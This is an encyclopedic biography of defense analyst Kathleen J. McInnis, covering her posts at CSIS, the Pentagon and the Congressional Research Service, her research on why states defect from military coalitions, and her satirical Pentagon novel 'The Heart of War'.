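# Kathleen J. McInnis: career and writing of a US defense analyst

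## How did Kathleen McInnis enter defense policy?

Kathleen J. McInnis is an American defense analyst and novelist. Her best-known works are a study of why states pull back from military coalitions and a satirical novel about the Pentagon. In April 2022, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington, announced that she had rejoined it as a senior fellow and as director of Smart Women, Smart Power, its initiative on women in international security and business (CSIS 2022). An undated CSIS interview page, *A Fresh Perspective on National Security Policy*, lists her as a senior fellow and the initiative's former director.

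McInnis grew up on military bases overseas, as she recalled in Towson University's *On My Bookshelf* (2019). She said in an interview for Military Press' *'Heart of War' takes readers inside Pentagon* that this was probably why she had never felt uneasy about the armed forces. She said she wanted to support the people who serve and help give them the right strategy. She graduated from Towson, a public university in Maryland, in 2001 with a bachelor's degree in international studies and political science.

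She then earned a master's degree in international relations from the London School of Economics in 2002. From 2001 to 2003 she also worked as a researcher in the UK House of Commons, covering the European Union, political-military relations between Britain and the United States, and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO).

During her first period at CSIS, from 2004 to 2006, McInnis analyzed US nuclear weapons strategy, European security and transatlantic relations. She also co-wrote *European Defense Integration*, a report on European forces, with Scruggs and three other colleagues. The project began in the summer of 2004, and CSIS released the 99-page report on October 12, 2005, according to Defense Industry Daily's *EU Procurement Challenges & Defense Weakness Debated*. European governments had adopted security strategies that called for more military capability than their likely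 budgets would buy, and the project looked for practical ways to close the gap by working with one another and with NATO and the EU.

Nick Witney, who ran the European Defence Agency, welcomed the report at its launch in Brussels. DefenceTalk's *Bridging the Gap Between European Strategy and Capabilities* (2005) reported that he agreed Europeans had no viable alternative to cooperation. His endorsement is weak evidence of the report's quality because his agency's job was to promote cooperation, but it does show that McInnis's early work reached the officials it concerned.

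### The Pentagon and the coalition in Afghanistan

In 2006 McInnis joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense (Policy), the mainly civilian Pentagon staff that advises the US defense secretary on strategy, alliances and operations. WestExec Advisors' *Michèle Flournoy* (2019) describes the head of this office as the secretary's principal adviser on forming defense policy and overseeing military plans. Flournoy, who co-wrote the CSIS report on European forces, led the office from February 2009 to February 2012.

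McInnis worked there on NATO's war in Afghanistan and on developing capabilities for stability operations, in which armed forces try to keep order and support government in an unstable country. In her 2019 book, *How and Why States Defect from Contemporary Military Coalitions*, she writes that she was a director for operations of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) between 2007 and 2009.

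ISAF was the coalition that NATO led in Afghanistan until 2014. It fought the Taliban and other armed groups and trained Afghan forces to take over the country's security. It was NATO's largest and most complex campaign up to that time. In August 2013, 49 nations belonged to it, many of them from outside NATO, which then had 28 members.

McInnis's team had to build this coalition and hold it together, which meant coordinating American operations with the allies' day to day. She worked on harmonizing the rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force, and on a long-term strategy for the war. She also pressed partner governments for more troops, because ISAF had long been short of them. By her account, the effort was constant, both at her own level and at the top of the US government.

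The matching was necessary because ISAF combined troops from many nations, and each government attached conditions to the troops it sent, which NATO calls "national caveats". McInnis (2013), in *On Cats and Coalitions*, explained the trouble they caused. A caveat could rule out certain kinds of operation or confine a contingent to one area. Caveats differed from nation to nation, and governments communicated them to commanders both formally and informally. A commander who wanted to move forces into a neighboring province therefore had to know which contingents were allowed to go. The contingents also differed in doctrine, training, logistics and willingness to take risks.

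The military differences stemmed from a dispute about the purpose of the mission. Until late 2009, the ISAF partners argued over whether they needed a "counterinsurgency" strategy or a "comprehensive approach". Both terms meant combining security, development and government. McInnis concedes that the dispute can look like one over words, but argues that the choice of words determined what soldiers could do. Many governments that favored a "comprehensive approach" disliked giving troops non-traditional tasks. As a result, NATO's guidance on police training and counter-narcotics was somewhat restricted, although both were considered essential to progress.

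The allies had reasons for their reservations, even if an official whose job is to get troops from them will tend to see those reservations as obstacles. The dissertation *Policy, Passion, and Probability*, which examines the coalition between January 2009 and July 2011, found that governments limited their commitments because their interests diverged and they feared entrapment, meaning being dragged further into an ally's war than their own interests justified. Fears of abandonment, by contrast, led the United States to commit more forces. This evidence suggests that better staff work could smooth out differences in planning but not remove the differences in interest that produced them.

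Some of the bargaining took place at high-level meetings. According to the author's note in Wickett and McInnis (2014), *NATO: Charting the Way Forward*, McInnis helped formulate and support US policy for two NATO summits, eight meetings of NATO defense ministers and four ministerial meetings of Regional Command-South, ISAF's command for southern Afghanistan. The note doesn't give places or dates, but NATO's leaders met in Riga in November 2006, in Bucharest in April 2008 and in Strasbourg and Kehl in April 2009, so her two summits were probably among those three. McInnis (2012), in *How shows like 'Homeland' insult real women in government*, also mentions "the battlefields of Afghanistan" among the places where she had worked.

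Around 2010, as the United States was sending reinforcements to southern Afghanistan, the Dutch and Canadian governments withdrew their troops from the region. Both later took on the less dangerous mission of training Afghan forces. McInnis argues that senior officials then had to focus on filling the gaps when they should have been focusing on the Taliban, though she grants that nobody can trace the full effect. The usual explanation at the Pentagon was that the two countries lacked "political will". She found this so unsatisfying that she later did a PhD on such withdrawals. The office also gave her material for her novel.

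### Caerus Associates and two disputed dates

Biographies of McInnis differ on whether she left the Pentagon in 2009 or 2010. The earliest dated one, which accompanies her *Homeland* article of November 2012, lists her years there as 2006 to 2009, as do her 2014 Defense One author page and the 2022 CSIS announcement. The paper by Wickett and McInnis, Towson University's magazine and her author page on the national security website War on the Rocks give the end date as 2010.

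Her own biographical notes differ on whether she left in 2009 or 2010. The Chatham House paper published in July 2014 gives 2010, but the note under McInnis (2014), *Transforming NATO for Next Generation Challenges*, from the same month, gives 2009. The 2012 biography, which is closest to the event, favors 2009, and her book also dates the end of her ISAF post to that year. A departure around the end of 2009 would explain both dates and fit what she did next.

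In 2010 McInnis co-founded Caerus Associates, a consulting firm. Its chairman was David Kilcullen, a former soldier and diplomat who had advised General David Petraeus in Iraq in 2007, according to Spirit of America's *Dr. David Kilcullen*. LittleSis' *Caerus Associates, LLC and Noetic Group have a generic relationship*, an entry in a user-edited database, quotes Kilcullen as dating the founding to January 2010. The firm started during a recession with no investors, clients or staff. Less than two years later, by Kilcullen's account, it had annual revenue of just under $10 million, a permanent team of 20, and 50 consultants and field staff. It ran field programs in Afghanistan and Africa.

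Caerus sold what it called "strategic design". According to its profile in The Water Network's *Caerus Associates*, the firm applied social science, and methods from development aid and stabilization, to places under pressure from conflict, rapid urban growth or scarce resources. This was similar to the stability operations McInnis had worked on in government.

Sources also give two dates for her departure from Caerus. *Kathleen J. McInnis*, a biography from the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, lists her as chief operating officer until 2011. Wickett and McInnis's Chatham House paper and War on the Rocks both give 2010 to 2012 for her time with the firm. The Chatham House paper is closer to the events, dating from 2014, whereas the WGBH biography mentions the publication of her book in 2019. The dates could both be right, since she may have given up the operating post in 2011 and left the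 company a year later.

### Chatham House and the future of NATO

By August 2013 McInnis was a research consultant at Chatham House, an independent international affairs institute in London. She was also an adjunct fellow at CSIS and a doctoral candidate in the Department of War Studies at King's College London.

Her main work at Chatham House was the 2014 paper on NATO, which she wrote with Xenia Wickett, the director of the institute's US Project. Russia had seized Crimea from Ukraine early that year, and NATO was winding down its operations in Afghanistan. The alliance's leaders were to meet in Wales on September 4 and 5. She and Wickett drew on three expert roundtables and a survey of what NATO members feared most.

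For the survey, the Chatham House team scored the official strategy documents of ten member states from 0 to 3 on how much they emphasized each threat. It then collected 30 anonymous ratings from national security experts and averaged the two sets, giving the experts' ratings more weight. Poland scored 3.00 for Russia and Eastern Europe and 1.33 for the Middle East and North Africa. Spain's scores were nearly the reverse, at 1.50 and 3.00. Even in the spring of the Crimean crisis, the United States scored 1.27 for Russia and 2.60 for the Middle East. The figures are rough because there were only about three experts per country, and Wickett and McInnis call them illustrative.

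They concluded that NATO should let smaller groups of members act on the threats that concerned them most, while all 28 continued to agree on strategic goals. Members had already worked this way informally in Afghanistan and Libya. They also called for earlier joint planning, forces better able to operate together, more efficient arms buying and closer ties with states outside the alliance. Their call for more public diplomacy deserves some caution, because NATO's own Public Diplomacy Division helped fund the study, and the claim that about 60 percent of people in NATO countries knew little or nothing about the alliance is based on one of the study's roundtables.

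Just before the Wales summit, McInnis (2014) brought the argument to a wider readership in *Four Questions for NATO's Leaders*, which the news site Defense One republished from Chatham House. She argued that new military initiatives would not be enough while basic questions about the alliance remained open. The Soviet threat had forced the allies to share a priority during the Cold War, but in 2014 they no longer did. She cited Italy as more worried about Libya and North Africa than about Russia. The survey supports her general point better than it supports this example. Italy scored 3.00 for the Middle East and North Africa, but its 2.75 for Russia and Eastern Europe was the highest score on Russia after Poland's.

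Divergent priorities matter because NATO acts by consensus. McInnis sees this as a strength, since a decision by every member has the will of the West's major democracies behind it. But agreement among 28 governments takes time, and she argues that Russia used that time to change the situation in Crimea before NATO could respond. She suggests giving commanders more authority in a crisis, or finding a threshold below which fewer than 28 members could decide. She does not say where the threshold would lie, which is the hard part, because a government that fears entrapment will be least willing to give up its veto over the decisions that a crisis makes urgent.

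In the article, McInnis also asks whether citizens know what NATO is for. Its formal work is defense, which covers combat, training foreign forces and stability operations. Bodies like the European Union and the United Nations usually handle problems such as organized crime or bad government. McInnis argues that if people expect NATO to provide this broader kind of security, they will judge it by tasks its leaders never gave it. She presents this as a possibility and cites no polling for it.

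Her last question concerns burden-sharing, the old argument over whether European members pay their fair share for defense. NATO members had agreed to spend two percent of gross domestic product on defense. McInnis calls this target necessary but insufficient because it measures spending rather than the resulting military capability, so a country could meet it and still lack the forces the alliance needs. She thought Russia's mixture of military and non-military methods in Crimea made this weakness more serious, since it was unclear which capabilities would counter them. She wanted the allies to settle that first and then agree on a new understanding of fair shares, but she proposed no measure to replace the two percent target.

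McInnis worked at Chatham House immediately before joining the Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for the US Congress. She was already at the Service when she completed her doctorate in 2017.

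## What did McInnis write for Congress and about military coalitions?

McInnis probably joined the Congressional Research Service (CRS) between the summer of 2014, when Chatham House was still publishing her work, and August 4, 2015, the date of her earliest known CRS report, *Coalition Contributions to Countering the Islamic State* (McInnis 2015). She signed that report as an analyst in international security. She was still an analyst in November 2018, according to the note under *Allies That Count* (McInnis 2018), her review of a book by Olivier Schmitt. By the time she left in 2022, she was a specialist.

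From 2015 she was also a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington policy institute. When CSIS (2022) announced her return on April 14, it said that fellowship ended in 2022. On the same day, the Atlantic Council's *McInnis featured in Foreign Policy and POLITICO* (2022) still listed her as a fellow of its Forward Defense program, which works on policies to strengthen US military power.

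CRS, part of the Library of Congress, answers questions from members of Congress, committees and their staff. Its analysts respond in briefings, confidential memoranda and reports that any congressional office can use. They serve both parties and would soon lose the trust of many clients if they recommended policies, so they describe the choices and the likely consequences of each, and leave the decision to the legislators.

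For this reason, the reports are poor evidence of what McInnis wanted the government to do, though they are good evidence of the subjects she knew and how she organized them. When a CRS report says that "some analysts contend" something, the view belongs to those analysts. Her book on coalitions is a better guide to her opinions, since she could take a side in it.

### Three reports for Congress

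Her 2015 report covered the coalition against the Islamic State, the armed group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. President Obama announced the coalition on September 10, 2014. Over 60 nations and organizations joined, and in Brussels that December 60 of them divided the work into five "lines of effort", each led by at least two countries. These covered military operations and training, foreign fighters, the group's finances, humanitarian relief and propaganda. The Congressional Research Service noted in an April 2016 update that the United States had nine lines of effort in its own strategy.

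McInnis tabulated the partners' contributions by country and capability and mapped which countries were training Iraqi forces at which bases. She found that each nation contributed according to its interests and particular strengths. She also found that no single authority set priorities among the military and civilian efforts, so "different actors often work at cross-purposes without intending to do so", a passage the Federation of American Scientists quoted in *Countering the Islamic State, and More from CRS*. This judgment is firmer than CRS reports usually offer. McInnis had spent years on such coordination problems in Afghanistan, where NATO at least supplied a common command structure.

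Her next major subject was the organization of the Pentagon. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the president's principal military adviser, clarified the chain of command and pushed officers to serve in posts shared between the services. Thirty years later, Congress was reviewing the act and the structure of the Defense Department as a whole. In *Goldwater-Nichols at 30*, McInnis (2016) found that most observers thought a review was justified. They also broadly agreed that the department had to become much more agile while keeping its strength, but they agreed on little about what to change. She wrote the report, which CRS first issued in April 2016, to help Congress compare competing proposals.

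Before 2018, few people outside Congress could easily read *Goldwater-Nichols at 30*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Reform* listed it among reports that Congress was withholding from online release, and the federation posted copies itself. Congress changed the policy in 2018 through Public Law 115-141, and the public can now read every version of the report published since then.

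The third report, *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge* (McInnis, Feickert and colleagues, 2017), examined whether and how the United States could use its armed forces to remove North Korea's nuclear weapons. In July 2017 North Korea had apparently tested its first intercontinental ballistic missiles, and some estimates held that by 2018 it might be able to hit the continental United States with a nuclear weapon. Trump administration officials were saying that all options were on the table. The report drew more attention than the first two. Bloomberg News was the first to write about it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge, & More from CRS*. McInnis coordinated the 67-page report and wrote it with five CRS specialists, so we can't be certain which passages are hers.

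The team set out seven options:

- keep the military status quo
- strengthen containment and deterrence
- deny North Korea delivery systems that could threaten the United States
- destroy its intercontinental missile facilities and launch pads
- destroy its nuclear facilities
- overthrow its government
- withdraw US forces

The Congressional Research Service stated that it neither favored nor opposed military action and could not verify whether leaders were considering any of these options. For example, it included regime change because Congress might need to know what that would involve, even though the secretaries of state and defense had said publicly in August 2017 that the United States had no interest in it.

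Any attack would have been dangerous because Greater Seoul, with about 23 million people, lies within range of North Korean artillery near the border. By conservative estimates, that artillery could cause tens of thousands of casualties in the South in the first hours of a war, even without nuclear weapons. Between 100,000 and 500,000 US soldiers and citizens were living in South Korea. If the North used nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, casualties could reach the millions, according to some estimates. Many experts expected the United States and South Korea to win within weeks, but they generally assumed that China and Russia would stay out.

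The CRS team also distinguished deterrence from "compellence", two aims that political debate tends to merge. Deterrence means preventing a state from doing something, such as starting a war. Compellence, a term from the strategist Thomas Schelling, means making a state reverse something it has already done. By these definitions, the United States had deterred war on the peninsula for decades but had failed to compel the North to give up its weapons. A government that thinks deterrence will continue to work has much less reason to risk a strike, so the distinction affects the choice among the seven options. Few analysts believed that North Korea would attack the United States unprovoked, although many feared that it might strike first if it thought an American attack was imminent. Others considered a nuclear-armed Kim Jong-un a greater danger than a regional war.

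None of the three reports is about emerging technology or autonomous weapons. The North Korea report covers missiles and warheads, but as an established kind of threat. CSIS listed her subjects at CRS as defense policy, military operations, civil-military relations, irregular warfare and global strategy. That list is a summary, so she could also have written a shorter paper on technology, but it suggests that technology wasn't one of her specialties there.

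### Why states pull back from coalitions

McInnis based her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Defection from Expeditionary Military Coalitions*, on the cases of Canada and the Netherlands. She developed it into a 302-page book, which Palgrave Macmillan published in the summer of 2019.

In *How and Why States Defect from Contemporary Military Coalitions*, McInnis calls it historically inaccurate to claim, as the 2015 US National Security Strategy did, that allies acting together always achieve more than the United States acting alone. Governments rarely question this belief, but coalition members bicker and seldom have a unified command down to the tactical level, and Napoleon said he preferred to fight against coalitions. If major powers plan to fight in coalitions anyway, they need to know what makes coalitions break up.

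She defines defection as a "non-routine abrogation of responsibilities in order to minimize operational risk", which a state carries out at its partners' expense and well before the mission ends. Scheduled troop rotations and going home when the job is done are therefore not defection. She avoids the words "withdrawal" and "exit" because they imply that all of a state's forces leave, which she found to be rare.

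States can reduce their part more quietly by moving to a safer task, as the Dutch and Canadians did when they took up training in Afghanistan, or by tightening their national caveats. For McInnis, caveats can count as defection only if a government adds them during the mission, because those set beforehand only show how much risk it was willing to take at the outset.

Britain's conduct in Iraq shows how hard defection can be to recognize. In September 2007, while the United States was sending reinforcements, Britain ended its combat operations in the southern city of Basra. The Americans wanted help in Baghdad, but Britain sent the troops to Afghanistan. About 4,000 British soldiers stayed at Basra airport to train and oversee Iraqi forces. Officials described the change as planned and orderly, but in private the two governments were frustrated with each other. McInnis thinks scholars had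 written so little about defection partly because coalition leaders and departing partners both want to look united.

She also rejects some familiar explanations for why states leave coalitions. Heavy losses do not automatically drive a state out. Denmark suffered some of the highest casualties per head in Afghanistan and stayed in Helmand province until near the end. States do not leave only when they are losing, since the Dutch and Canadians left southern Afghanistan when defeat was far from clear. Public opposition isn't decisive either. South Korea sent troops to Iraq despite widespread protests and raised their number from 700 into the thousands before withdrawing them in 2008.

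McInnis's own explanation is that a government starts looking for a way out of a coalition when it sees the political and military risks rising, and that pressure from allies and the wider world then largely determines which way out it chooses. The government can bring everyone home if that pressure is weak, but looks for a less dangerous job in the same coalition or a related one if it is strong. McInnis calls the constraints that make a complete departure difficult "tethering".

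This approach belongs to neoclassical realism, a school of international relations whose scholars hold that outside pressures shape foreign policy through domestic politics. In the book's second chapter, *Understanding Contemporary Military Coalitions and Coalition Defection*, McInnis also draws on prospect theory, the finding from psychology that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. She argues that if this also applies to governments, a dangerous coalition will become harder to sustain the longer it lasts.

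Governments feel pressure to stay in a coalition partly because they gain from taking part. McInnis recalls from her time at the Pentagon that countries with larger and riskier contributions got more access to senior US officials, which they used to discuss matters unrelated to the war. In the fifth chapter, *Further Applying the Theoretical Framework*, she notes that France announced its return to NATO's command structures at nearly the same time as it decided to send a battalion task force to Afghanistan's Kapisa province, which she does not consider a coincidence.

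### The Dutch in Uruzgan

The Netherlands is one of her two detailed cases. Dutch governments had reason to see military missions as politically dangerous. A report on Dutch peacekeepers' failure to protect the Bosnian town of Srebrenica from a massacre in 1995 had brought down a government in 2002. In 2006 parliament nevertheless approved a mission to Uruzgan, a province in southern Afghanistan. The main Dutch forces there were about 1,000 troops at Tarin Kowt and 370 at Deh Rawood, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Coalition forces*. They worked alongside a reconstruction team that included Americans and Australians.

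In November 2007, the Dutch government extended its mission in Uruzgan to 2010, against public opinion and after allies had promised some additional troops. As the new end date approached, the United States and NATO asked the Dutch to stay. The governing parties could not agree, and Jan Peter Balkenende's cabinet collapsed over the issue in February 2010. Dutch troops ended their mission that August. Australia refused to take over leadership of the province, so the United States sent more of its own forces.

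The war had just brought down the Dutch government, and the next one, under Mark Rutte, could easily have stayed away. Instead it sent a police-training mission to Kunduz in the north, which McInnis attributes to the Netherlands' relationships within NATO. In her account, the Dutch left Uruzgan because the political risk was rising and returned in a safer role because of alliance pressure. "Lack of political will", the phrase she had heard at the Pentagon, might explain the departure but not the return.

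The Dutch case fits her explanation better than her definition. She requires a defection to be "non-routine", but the Dutch had announced their end date more than two years ahead and had outlined plans for replacing their troops as early as 2008. A Dutch official could reasonably say that the country had served its agreed term and had even extended it once. McInnis counts the departure as a defection because it came years before the coalition's mission ended and left the partners to fill the gap. On that reading, a state that agrees to a fixed term in an open-ended war can become a defector by keeping to its schedule.

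### How strong is the evidence?

McInnis combined the two case studies with a dataset on coalition participation and interviews with officials in several countries, including Australia, Japan and Lithuania. To find defections in the data, she ranked troop withdrawals by size, divided them into four equal groups, and tried to determine whether the larger ones had been planned. She acknowledges that this method is blunt. She often couldn't tell whether the smaller withdrawals had been planned, so her data are a poor guide to how often small contributors defect.

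Yearly troop figures for Operation Enduring Freedom, the US-led campaign against terrorism that began in 2001, are classified. Many national caveats are too, so McInnis could study one of the less visible forms of defection only loosely. She treats her figures from the 1990s as illustrative, except those for United Nations missions. The dataset also ends in 2012, two years before the coalition against the Islamic State formed. She relied on machine translation for the Dutch debates. It was good enough to follow the broad course of an argument, but it was a weakness in a study of how politicians perceived risk.

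The two countries studied in detail, Canada and the Netherlands, both defected, and a theory built on defectors might apply equally well to states that stayed. McInnis tries to address this in the fifth chapter by applying her framework to states that remained in coalitions, but she covers them all in that one chapter, while Canada and the Netherlands have a chapter each. Perceived risk is also hard to measure separately from the decision it is supposed to explain, because the clearest sign that a government finds a mission too dangerous is often that it wants to leave.

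No journal review of the book has been found, but later research partly tests its argument. Mello (2020), in *Paths towards Coalition Defection*, studied why democracies withdrew from the Iraq War. In Spain, the textbook case, a newly elected left-wing leader reversed an unpopular policy, but Mello found that the leaders who had sent the troops often withdrew them too, without facing an election when they announced it. That supports McInnis's decision to look beyond changes of government. He also found that casualties mattered more than earlier research had assumed. The Danish example doesn't disprove this, because it shows only that heavy losses alone are not enough to make a state leave.

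*Big Ambitions on Small Budgets*, a Leiden University student thesis by van Eijk, challenges McInnis more directly. Van Eijk uses her definition of a coalition to study Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands in the fight against the Islamic State, and concludes that these small states cut back mainly because their armed forces lacked the capacity to continue. If so, rising risk was not the main trigger, and McInnis's definition, which requires a wish to reduce risk, may not cover such cases. The second half of her explanation fits the evidence better, because all three countries stayed in the coalition in a smaller role to protect the security and foreign policy interests that had led them to join.

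## Why did a defense analyst write a novel about the Pentagon?

McInnis published *The Heart of War: Misadventures in the Pentagon* with Post Hill Press in September 2018, while she was still writing reports for Congress and a year before her book on coalitions came out. Its narrator is Heather Reilly, a 28-year-old anti-war activist with a new doctorate. Her brother Jon died fighting the Taliban, and she has student loans, so she takes a post at the Pentagon to work on a peace plan for Afghanistan. On her first day she learns that the post no longer exists. The department moves her to the Coalition Affairs office, which is trying to counter Russia, a country she knows little about. Her new boss is Ariane Fletcher, a deputy assistant secretary of defense whom people in the building call the "Wicked Witch of the Pentagon".

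The publisher advertised the book as *The Devil Wears Prada* meets *Catch-22*, a cross between a comedy about a frightening boss and Joseph Heller's satire of military bureaucracy. It is an office novel with a love story, about how officials get a policy approved rather than about future weapons.

### From notes to fiction

McInnis has traced the idea for the novel to a flight over Kabul. During her Pentagon years she sometimes traveled with Robert Gates, then the defense secretary. On one trip she accepted an invitation to sit on the edge of a Chinook helicopter's open ramp, held by a thin canvas harness. She was terrified, and it occurred to her that she could write about how a young woman like herself came to be there.

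McInnis began with short nonfiction sketches of Pentagon life. Some of that life was painful, because a decision an official contributed to could later lead to the deaths of Afghans, Iraqis or American soldiers, and she thought it would be disingenuous to leave this out. She came to believe that only fiction would let her express what the work had meant.

She gave a more analytical reason in an October 2018 entry for a book blog, Zeringue's *What is Kathleen J. McInnis reading?* (2018). She wrote that fiction helped her understand the world in a "non-methodologically bound way", and that she wanted to explain "the often-wacky way we do national security". Her doctoral thesis had required definitions, selected cases and a dataset. A novelist needs none of these and can write about fear or office spite, which are hard to code in a dataset. But a reader can't tell from the novel how typical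 any episode is.

McInnis had never written fiction before. As she recalled in Zeringue's *Kathleen J. McInnis's "The Heart of War," the movie* (2018), she started like an analyst, with a book that gave each character an actor's headshot, a biography and a Myers-Briggs personality type. Over five years of rewriting, the characters changed so much that she stopped using the notes. She told Towson University that Stephen King's *On Writing* had made her feel she could "write my truth".

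McInnis began the novel in 2013, five years before it was published and before she joined the Congressional Research Service. The service's rule against recommending policies therefore can't have been her original reason for writing fiction, although a novel was a convenient place for opinions once she worked there.

### How a bad plan moves forward

Early in the book, a more influential staffer presents a policy idea to a four-star general, and Reilly unintentionally exposes its flaw in front of everyone. Wong (2019), in *Bureaucrats in the Defense Department*, remarks that anyone who had passed high-school world history would have seen the flaw. The general agrees with Reilly and invites her to present her own proposal, but Fletcher makes her present a different plan, which she doesn't believe in. Wong, a RAND Corporation researcher who had once been an analyst at Marine Corps headquarters,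 reads the episode as showing that a staffer's office matters more than the quality of the idea.

Fletcher's plan is apparently the one that occupies most of the novel. It would make Moldova, a small former Soviet republic next to Ukraine, the center of American efforts against Russian expansion. Reilly at first finds it laughable. According to Acolytes of War's *Inside the Puzzle Palace*, a review by a former Army officer, the plan becomes more credible as it passes among Pentagon agencies, the State Department and foreign allies. Ambitious officials find they can use it to raise their own standing. Some characters warn that the deployment it requires could "cause World War III".

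A plan like this moves slowly because many offices have to approve it. Wong remembers a yellow routing sheet with dozens of signature blocks, one for each person who had to sign his paper before a decision-maker could see it. He would send the paper to the next office and remind the staff there a few days later. Anyone on the list can hold a paper up, so staff try to win people over or go around them. Reilly and her mentor gather support with a box of doughnut holes. Reilly also writes a blunt, unauthorized memo that spreads through the building and impresses generals and senators. Fletcher scolds her for it, and nearly explodes when another uncensored memo accidentally reaches a senator, even though the senator finds it valuable.

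Wong explains the logic behind Fletcher's anger well. A company can judge its actions by its profits, but a government department often can't tell whether an action worked, so it checks whether people followed the procedure. In another scene, colleagues mock Reilly as a useless academic for giving the defense secretary detailed talking points. She finds an old set that has already been approved and changes the name of the country. This is a sensible way to get a paper approved, but it gives the secretary nothing new to say.

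The two reviewers disagree about what causes all this. Wong blames the organization, in which overworked staff have to satisfy too many offices and follow the process. The Acolytes of War reviewer sees a contest for status, in which people back a policy partly because it will help their careers. A reform that removed half the signatures would help if Wong is right, but it would do little about officials who fight other offices for advantage. The novel has evidence for both views, and Wong admits that some staffers he knew enjoyed fighting other offices whatever the issue.

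The president is largely missing from the novel, and as Acolytes of War points out, White House directives hardly affect the characters' decisions. This is a serious gap in a story about sending forces to confront Russia, since a president would have to approve such a move. The novel therefore shows how staff prepare a decision better than it shows how the government makes one.

### Civilians and women

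Most fiction about the American military is about people in uniform. In a *New York Times* review, Loren DeJonge Schulman praised McInnis for writing about the civilians, particularly the women, who work beside them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, excerpted the review as *The Messy Reality Inside the Pentagon, Captured in Fiction* (2018). Schulman had worked for the Defense Department and the National Security Council and, like Reilly, had first entered the Pentagon as a 28-year-old civilian. She also interviewed McInnis about her time there and how the policy process really works, according to Post Hill Press' *Kathleen McInnis Interviewed by The New York Times*.

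Webb (2018), in *Murphy's Law and Learning to Love the Pentagon*, notes that military officers have handbooks for a Pentagon posting but young civilians have none. Webb, a policy analyst at a defense contractor, would give new employees McInnis's novel. She recognized the "bait and switch" of Reilly's first day as a common hiring problem. She also recognized the unceremonious way civilians swear their oath to the Constitution, in a drab room full of cubicles, though contractors never take the oath.

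Webb thinks many young civilians start the job without having decided whether they are willing to work for the military, often because they had hoped to work at the State Department or in a university. They have to decide on the job, as Reilly does. Wong disagrees, because his dealings with them suggested that many had considered the question at least a little. Both are generalizing from people they know. McInnis's own experience doesn't settle the disagreement, since she never had Reilly's doubts about the armed forces.

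Fletcher is the novel's main portrait of a woman with power. McInnis told Military Press that she based the character on several female leaders she or her friends had encountered. Fletcher has advanced in a male-dominated institution by becoming more aggressive than the men. She also directs that aggression at other women, which Reilly's Air Force colleague, Colonel Tom Voight, calls "pink on pink violence". McInnis said that some women in the field had been vicious to each other, but she had also known "amazing sisters" who believed in mentoring. By the end of the book, Fletcher has become a mentor to Reilly.

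McInnis was already thinking about fictional women in government in 2012, when she wrote an article about *Homeland*, a television series about the CIA officer Carrie Mathison. She complained that Carrie behaved illegally and unprofessionally. Howard Gordon, one of the show's creators, had told *Newsweek* that the writers wanted a character nobody believed and had "exploited the sexism" of the CIA to get one. McInnis wondered whether they had made that sexism worse, and doubted that anyone who made Carrie's mistakes would be trusted. Reilly also makes mistakes, such as sitting in the wrong place at a meeting and getting into trouble for going to the bathroom without an escort. But her colleagues come to rely on her judgment, so the novel can be read as a reply to *Homeland*.

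Reilly's success damages her home life, and her engagement collapses. McInnis thinks keeping women in the Pentagon is harder than recruiting them, because a fair number leave national security careers to put their personal lives first. She was still discussing the subject years later, when she directed Smart Women, Smart Power and appeared on the National Security Institute's *Heart of War* podcast episode.

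### Accurate about the office, fanciful about the career

People who had worked in or around the Pentagon mostly found the book true to life. Steve Leonard, a former senior military strategist, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the scenery was "detailed and accurate" and that the book read more like a memoir than fiction. Lindy Kyzer, who had worked in the Pentagon in her twenties, chose it for the book club of ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances. She quoted Reilly telling her fiancé that the Pentagon is like any other office, with cubicles, PowerPoint and memos, except that the memos tend to be about things that could lead to war.

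These readers know the Pentagon, but they also belong to McInnis's professional world. Wong and Webb reviewed the novel for War on the Rocks, which had published her work, and Leonard had often contributed to a project at the Atlantic Council, where McInnis was a fellow. Still, several of them independently picked out the same jargon, delays and gallows humor, which is good evidence that she got the atmosphere right, though much weaker evidence about the plot.

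The Acolytes of War reviewer, who never served at the Pentagon, calls the novel "mostly fanciful", and the plot supports that judgment. Two memos bring Reilly to the attention of the defense secretary and then of the head of the Senate Armed Services Committee. She wins a senior post with the Joint Chiefs of Staff and leaves for Afghanistan to lead a peace initiative, accompanied by her new love interest, an Army colonel whose life her brother died saving. All of this happens within half a year. For contrast, the reviewer repeats a former assistant secretary of the Army's story about four colonels and three senior civilians crowding around a computer to debate one word on a slide. Webb, whose complaint about plausibility was smaller, found Reilly's swing from a vegan fiancé to a one-night stand with a Navy commander unlike anything she knew of dating in Washington.

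McInnis has said that she made up the characters but drew on her own or her friends' experiences for the setting and the mishaps.

The more serious criticism concerns how the novel portrays the system. Reilly arrives as a skeptic and comes to believe in it. The Acolytes of War reviewer notes with some disbelief that the novel describes Reilly's favorite colleagues as "the best and the brightest" without irony. Since David Halberstam's 1972 book of that name, Americans have associated the phrase with the clever officials who led the country into the Vietnam War. The reviewer adds that people who distrust a "deep state" could cite the novel as evidence of a clever, closed circle whose work the public cannot see, though McInnis plainly did not intend this.

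Others thought the novel's criticism mild or its defense of officials convincing. In *The Heart of War*, a review for the trade magazine Foreword Reviews, Leavitt called the book an "effective if gentle critique". Wong admired its defense of officials' noble intentions, but he finished it frustrated, wondering how anyone could improve the process, and noted that McInnis offers no solutions.

McInnis told Military Press that Pentagon officials "aren't evil warmongers" and are the people least likely to recommend war, because their friends would suffer in it. Her plot is harsher on them, since well-meaning people spend months promoting a risky deployment that their best analyst doubted from the start. McInnis also said she wanted to explore why the United States keeps using its military in the same ways and expecting different results. The Moldova plan suggests that this happens because officials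 can succeed by moving a plan along, whether or not it is wise. The happy ending weakens this criticism, because the best analyst wins recognition and a promotion in the same system that advanced a poor plan.

### Stories as a tool for strategists

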